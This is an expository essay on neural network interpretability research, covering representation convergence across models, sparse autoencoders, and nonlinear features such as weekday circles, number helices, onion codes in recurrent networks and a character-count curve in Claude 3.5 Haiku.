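In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that separately trained networks converge on the same representation, and more so as they improve. If they do, the world they have in common would be an obvious explanation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) connects this convergence to linear features.

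One study compared 30 representations of captioned photographs, from text models, image models and models trained on both. It measured agreement between two models by taking each item's ten nearest neighbours in one and counting how many were also among its ten nearest in the other.

In their account, every object has a small set of attributes, and a model represents the object as a weighted sum of the attributes' directions plus noise. An object's attributes are the same for all models, but the weights, directions and noise differ. Two photographs that share many attributes should be neighbours in every good model, even if larger distances differ between models.

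To extract the attributes, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Their list had 16,384 directions, and each item used 32 to 128 of them. The resulting codes usually agreed more closely between models than the original activations did, especially between images and text. However, they discarded directions that were active for more than 10% of items. Subtracting the average activation vector also improved agreement for every pair of models, so part of the gain from sparse codes may come from removing what most items have in common.

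The amount of training data also mattered. Text models agreed more about common words than rare ones, and the drop in agreement was proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is how sampling error scales. The pattern held among single-token words and within a single part of speech.

Agreement between two text models is weak evidence about the world, because both may have learned the same word counts with the same objective. Bangachev and colleagues doubt that a shared PMI table explains agreement in general. The table may differ between text and images, and ordinary embeddings can match it only if it has few important dimensions and essentially no negative eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues found about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones in Wikipedia's table, so they could predict the waves' relative sizes but usually not their absolute sizes.

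Images and text have little surface resemblance, so if a model trained only on images and a model trained only on text represent the same scenes as similar, the most likely reason is the content of the scenes. But people chose what to photograph and what to mention, so the match may reflect human interests as well as the world.

Even this agreement shows only that the models treat the same things as similar, which doesn't establish that they store attributes as directions. Bending a line of points gently into a curve leaves each point's nearest neighbours unchanged, so two models could agree perfectly on neighbours while one used a straight line and the other a curve. Sparse autoencoders don't remove the ambiguity, because they can only describe activations as sums of directions. The networks also share linear components, as do the seven language models trained on Othello.

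Replacing the matrices that read a network's middle layers, as proposed earlier, could separate the content from the form here if it were done in one network trained on images and another trained on text, both with nonlinear output layers too. If the two networks still agreed on which inputs are neighbours but linear probes stopped working, the shared linear form would have come from the matrices.

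## Features that are not single directions

Researchers have found features that don't lie along single directions in networks with all their usual matrices. Lee and colleagues list circles, spirals and onion-like codes as counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. These codes contradict different claims. A circle needs two dimensions, but a linear probe can read both of its coordinates and a fixed matrix can move a point around it. Linear probes can't read the onion-like codes of some small recurrent networks at all.

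### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched language models for features that need more than one dimension. They excluded pairs of features that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, and sets of features that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle passes this test. Its two coordinates are not independent, however the axes are turned, because a point at 1 on the horizontal axis of a unit circle must be at 0 on the vertical one.

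"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" groups the directions a sparse autoencoder learns by how similar they are, then rebuilds the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, it finds groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lie in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, days ranked 9th, months 28th and years 15th on an automatic score for how hard a feature is to split into simpler ones. Mistral 7B also has circles for days and months.

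To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They moved the activations for "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those for the other day. Positions between the days are also meaningful. Phrases like "very early on Monday" shifted the point towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday.

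A weekday representation that evolves linearly should form a circle because, as in the limit-cycle example, a repeating quantity needs two coordinates to evolve linearly. If each day multiplied a single nonzero number by a constant λ, the number would return to its starting value after a week only if λ⁷ = 1. The only real solution is λ = 1, so the number would never change. The weekday circle is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every feature is one direction, but it is compatible with linear evolution.

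Finding these circles in a model doesn't show that the model rotates them to compute its answers. GPT-2 has the circles, but skill at calendar arithmetic can't be the reason, because it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, compared with 31 and 125 for Mistral 7B.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around a circle of months, even when it answers correctly. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. They copied the relevant part of the activations from such questions into plain addition prompts. In over 60% of cases, the model then output the predicted sum, such as 14, or occasionally the sum plus 100. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as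 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. The model completes the sum at layer 18, but a circle for the answer's month appears only at layers 22 to 25.

Feucht and colleagues' result is compatible with the earlier interventions, because moving a point on the circle changes which month the model reads from the question, whatever it does with the month afterwards. But the result weakens the idea that the circle exists because rotating it makes prediction easy. The symmetry of word counts would produce the circle whether or not any later layer rotates it.

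### Helices for numbers

The numbers that the model adds have a geometry of their own. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers below 100. They looked for repeating patterns in GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360, and found strong ones with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The activations also contained a roughly straight component that grew with the number. The researchers added a period of 100, partly because people count in tens, and modelled each number a as a weighted sum of nine quantities:

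a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period, this would trace a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. With four, it combines four circles and a line.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests the helix by running GPT-J on a sum and replacing the activations for the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number. This raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when the real activations for the different number were used. Keeping only the nine strongest patterns in the real activations raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. The helix did worse than the nine strongest patterns on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it doesn't capture everything GPT-J represents about numbers.

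A linear probe can read a number from the helix's straight component. Adding 1 to the number also changes the helix linearly. It turns the circle of period 10 by 36 degrees and the circle of period 5 by 72 degrees, and it raises the straight component by a fixed amount. One matrix can do all of this if the helix's coordinates also include a constant. Adding 1 changes the polynomial terms linearly too. For example, (a + 1)² = a² + 2a + 1, which is a weighted sum of a², a and 1. This linearity therefore can't explain why the helix fits so much better than the polynomial.

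The helix's periods appear to reflect how people write numbers. The last digit repeats every ten numbers, but ten has no special role in quantities themselves. GPT-J's linear component also jumps at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. These details come from the decimal notation in the training text, even though the network uses the helix to do correct arithmetic.

Adding two numbers that both vary takes more than a fixed matrix. Combining the angles α and β requires products, as in

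cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that the models use identities like this one but couldn't isolate the step. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP's neurons. These neurons form clusters that each handle one period, and the model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

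If the model uses these circles to compute its answers, improving the circles should improve the answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, using month questions with sums of up to 96. Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 36.3% of them correctly. They trained a small set of extra weights to move the activations towards perfect circles representing the starting month's number and the number of months to add, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, although the training never used the correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers reached 71.9%.

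The circles alone did not cause this improvement. When the researchers copied only the sharpened circles into the original model, accuracy was 37.3%, hardly better than before. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most. Training towards the ideal shape must therefore have changed other parts of the activations that the answer depends on, so the circles are an incomplete description of what the network uses, even though they were accurate enough to guide training.

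### Onions in recurrent networks

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that no fixed linear map can read. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine symbols, chosen at random from 30, and then repeat them in order. After reading the last symbol, the network has to hold the whole sequence in a single list of 48 to 1,024 activations, depending on the network.

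The smallest networks gave each symbol one direction and encoded its position in the sequence as the length of a vector in that direction, with earlier symbols getting longer vectors. To repeat the sequence, the network produced the symbol with the longest vector, subtracted that vector, and continued with what remained.

One activation is enough to show how this works. Suppose there are two symbols, +1 and −1, and each position counts 0.4 times as much as the one before. The network stores

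h = first + 0.4 × second + 0.16 × third

The sequence +1, −1, +1 gives h = 0.76. h is positive, so the first symbol was +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second was −1. Adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third was +1. Later symbols cannot outweigh an earlier one, because 0.4 + 0.16 is less than 1.

A linear probe for the second symbol fails on this code, even though the state h is a weighted sum of the symbols. The second symbol is +1 when h is 1.56, 1.24, −0.44 or −0.76, and −1 when h is 0.76, 0.44, −1.24 or −1.56. These two groups alternate along the line, so no single threshold separates them.

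Csordás and colleagues trained several kinds of probe to recover entire sequences from the trained networks. Their onion probe peels off one symbol at a time.

| Activations | Linear probe | MLP probe | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1% | 2% | 92% |
| 64 | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 512 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The MLP probe also failed on the small networks, even though they could repeat at least 95% of sequences perfectly. So when linear and nonlinear probes both fail, a network may still contain the information in a form that neither can decode.

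The difference between small and large networks comes from their gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters memory. In a network with 64 activations, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered more weakly than the one before. In a network with 1,024, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which gave each position its own set of activations. Swapping a linear subspace could therefore change one symbol in the largest networks, and it worked every time, but it never worked in networks with 64 activations.

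Besides width, the networks' input affected whether the representation was linear. While repeating a sequence, these networks received their previous output as input, which identified what to subtract. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks without this input. With 64 activations, those networks still solved the task, but a linear probe now recovered 89% of sequences. The task and the number of activations were the same, so the representation became linear because of how the network had to read its memory. This is difficult to explain by structure in the world, and fits the view that the components that read a representation shape its format.

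Steering worked on the onion representation even though linear probes did not. The researchers changed the symbol at a given position by subtracting a vector for the old symbol and adding one for the new symbol, both scaled for that position. With 64 activations, this produced the right sequence 87% of the time. So Veitch's warning that probes and steering vectors needn't agree applies to real networks.

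Csordás and colleagues found onions only in small GRUs, on a task that requires recalling symbols in a fixed order. An onion wouldn't suit a network that needs to look up the fifth symbol without recalling the first four. The researchers suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, which must fit a huge number of features into the residual stream, but they didn't test this.

### A curve for counting characters

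Linear probes can also succeed on features that don't lie on a line, as in the half-circle example. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. Tokens vary in length, so the model has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

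A linear probe recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. In these six dimensions only, the researchers replaced the activations for the true count with those for another count, and this changed whether the model started a new line. The curve is therefore part of the computation, as the curve in the mountain-car network was.

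A straight line would be much less useful for the attention heads that compare the count with the line width. An attention score is the dot product of two vectors, so if both quantities lay on straight lines through the origin, the score would be proportional to count times width. A count of 45 would then score three times as high against a width of 150 as against a width of 50, so the score wouldn't show that the line of text was nearly full. If the quantities lie on curves, the score can peak when the two values are close.

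Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. One head's matrices rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The cosine similarity of matching points rises from at most 0.25 in the residual stream to almost 1 inside the head. In effect, the matrix shifts every count by the same few characters, much as a Koopman matrix advances every state by the same time step. A matrix that does this for 150 counts in a few dimensions might not have existed. The curve therefore has a form of linear evolution, along the count instead of over time, which is useful because attention uses matrices to make comparisons.

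A line would also have trouble separating 150 values. For neighbouring counts to be far enough apart to distinguish despite noise, the vector for 150 would have to be much longer than the vector for 1, and normalisation layers would remove most of that difference. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart using vectors of similar length.

The network builds the curve by summing the outputs of the important heads in the first layer, each of which writes along nearly a single direction. The geometry becomes simpler again near the end of the network, where the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

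### Why values form curves

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a more general reason for such curves, which is that the components that read the features are linear. Later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the activations. If a value z between 0 and 1 lies on a straight line, these sums can only rise or fall steadily with z. If the activations contain both z and z², a weighted sum can also give z − z², which peaks in the middle. Each extra function of z increases the range of functions that a weighted sum can produce and bends the representation into another dimension.

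They also explain what distance along a curve means. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two points is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. If points whose values differ by a small amount d have a cosine similarity of about 1 − cd², where c is a constant, they are about √(2c) × d apart. Length along the curve is the sum of many such small steps, so it is proportional to the difference in value, even though the straight-line distance between far-apart points may not be.

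For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distance along the curve matched distance in the calendar with a correlation of 0.97. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order, but the curve stretched recent years, so distances along it didn't match the calendar. Modell and colleagues then tried the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out, and got a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910. They chose the scale after the simpler one had failed, so the exact formula is weaker evidence than the stretching itself. The stretching may come from the text, since calendar time passes evenly but people writing in the 2010s probably had more reason to distinguish recent years.

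### What sparse autoencoders do to a curve

A sparse autoencoder with a separate direction for each weekday needs only one of them to represent a day, whereas one with only the two axes of the weekday circle's plane would need both for most points on the circle. Engels and colleagues argue that the pressure to use few directions at once therefore favours dividing a circle into many pieces. Modell and colleagues conjecture that the same thing happens on other curves, and that it causes much of feature splitting, in which one feature breaks up into several narrower ones.

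Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts along more than one direction. Gurnee and colleagues studied these counts using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers, with ten million features. Ten of the features tracked the character count, each over its own range. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Because the ranges overlapped, most counts activated two features, whose relative strengths gave the position between them. The ten features closely reproduced the model's average activations for all 150 counts, apart from slight kinks.

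The pieces therefore preserve the curve, but the list doesn't show that they belong together, so a long list of interpretable directions isn't evidence of separate features. The angles between the directions give some evidence of which ones belong together, since neighbouring pieces of a curve point in similar directions. This is why the search by Engels and colleagues could find the circles.

Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions valid, but argue that the list of features imposes a "complexity tax". The ten features for the count and a similar set for the line width interact in many pairs, and a single rotation of a curve can summarise these interactions. The features were still necessary for the discovery. The researchers had first tried linear probes, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

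### Whether a curve still counts as linear

Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in one sense, because each lies in a flat subspace with few dimensions. Modell and colleagues state a multidimensional version of the hypothesis, in which a network's activations are a sum of features and each feature contributes a vector from its own subspace, multiplied by a strength. This version covers circles, helices and the character-count curve. A defender of single directions can also replace the curve with its ten pieces and call each piece a feature.

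These replies are correct, but without a limit on the number of dimensions or pieces, they are as uninformative as the list with an entry for every Othello position. The finding that six dimensions are nearly enough for 150 counts is informative because it could have been false.

With such a limit, the multidimensional version is still falsifiable. It requires different features to have separate subspaces, but in the smallest GRUs all nine positions share one. A defender could respond by first applying a nonlinear map that separates the layers of the onion representation. Csordás and colleagues construct such a map, and each position has its own subspace in the output.

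If any nonlinear map is allowed, however, the hypothesis becomes trivial. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows this for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swaps one variable's value between two inputs, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Different inputs usually produce different activations, so a flexible enough map can identify the input and compute any of the algorithm's variables from it. Unrestricted maps can therefore match almost any algorithm to almost any network. Nonlinear maps succeeded on over 80% of swaps even in untrained networks with random weights.

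Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, but that assumes the linear encoding in dispute. An intermediate approach is to propose a specific shape with few adjustable parameters, test it against alternatives, and reject it if they do as well. In the onion intervention, the scale depends exponentially on position. When Csordás and colleagues removed that exponential dependence, accuracy fell to 21%. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to numbers in a scrambled order, and it no longer affected the model's answers.

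Such tests require someone to guess the shape first, which is easier for a character count than for an emotion or a legal concept. Engels and colleagues searched for multidimensional features automatically but found few others that they could interpret. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed them.
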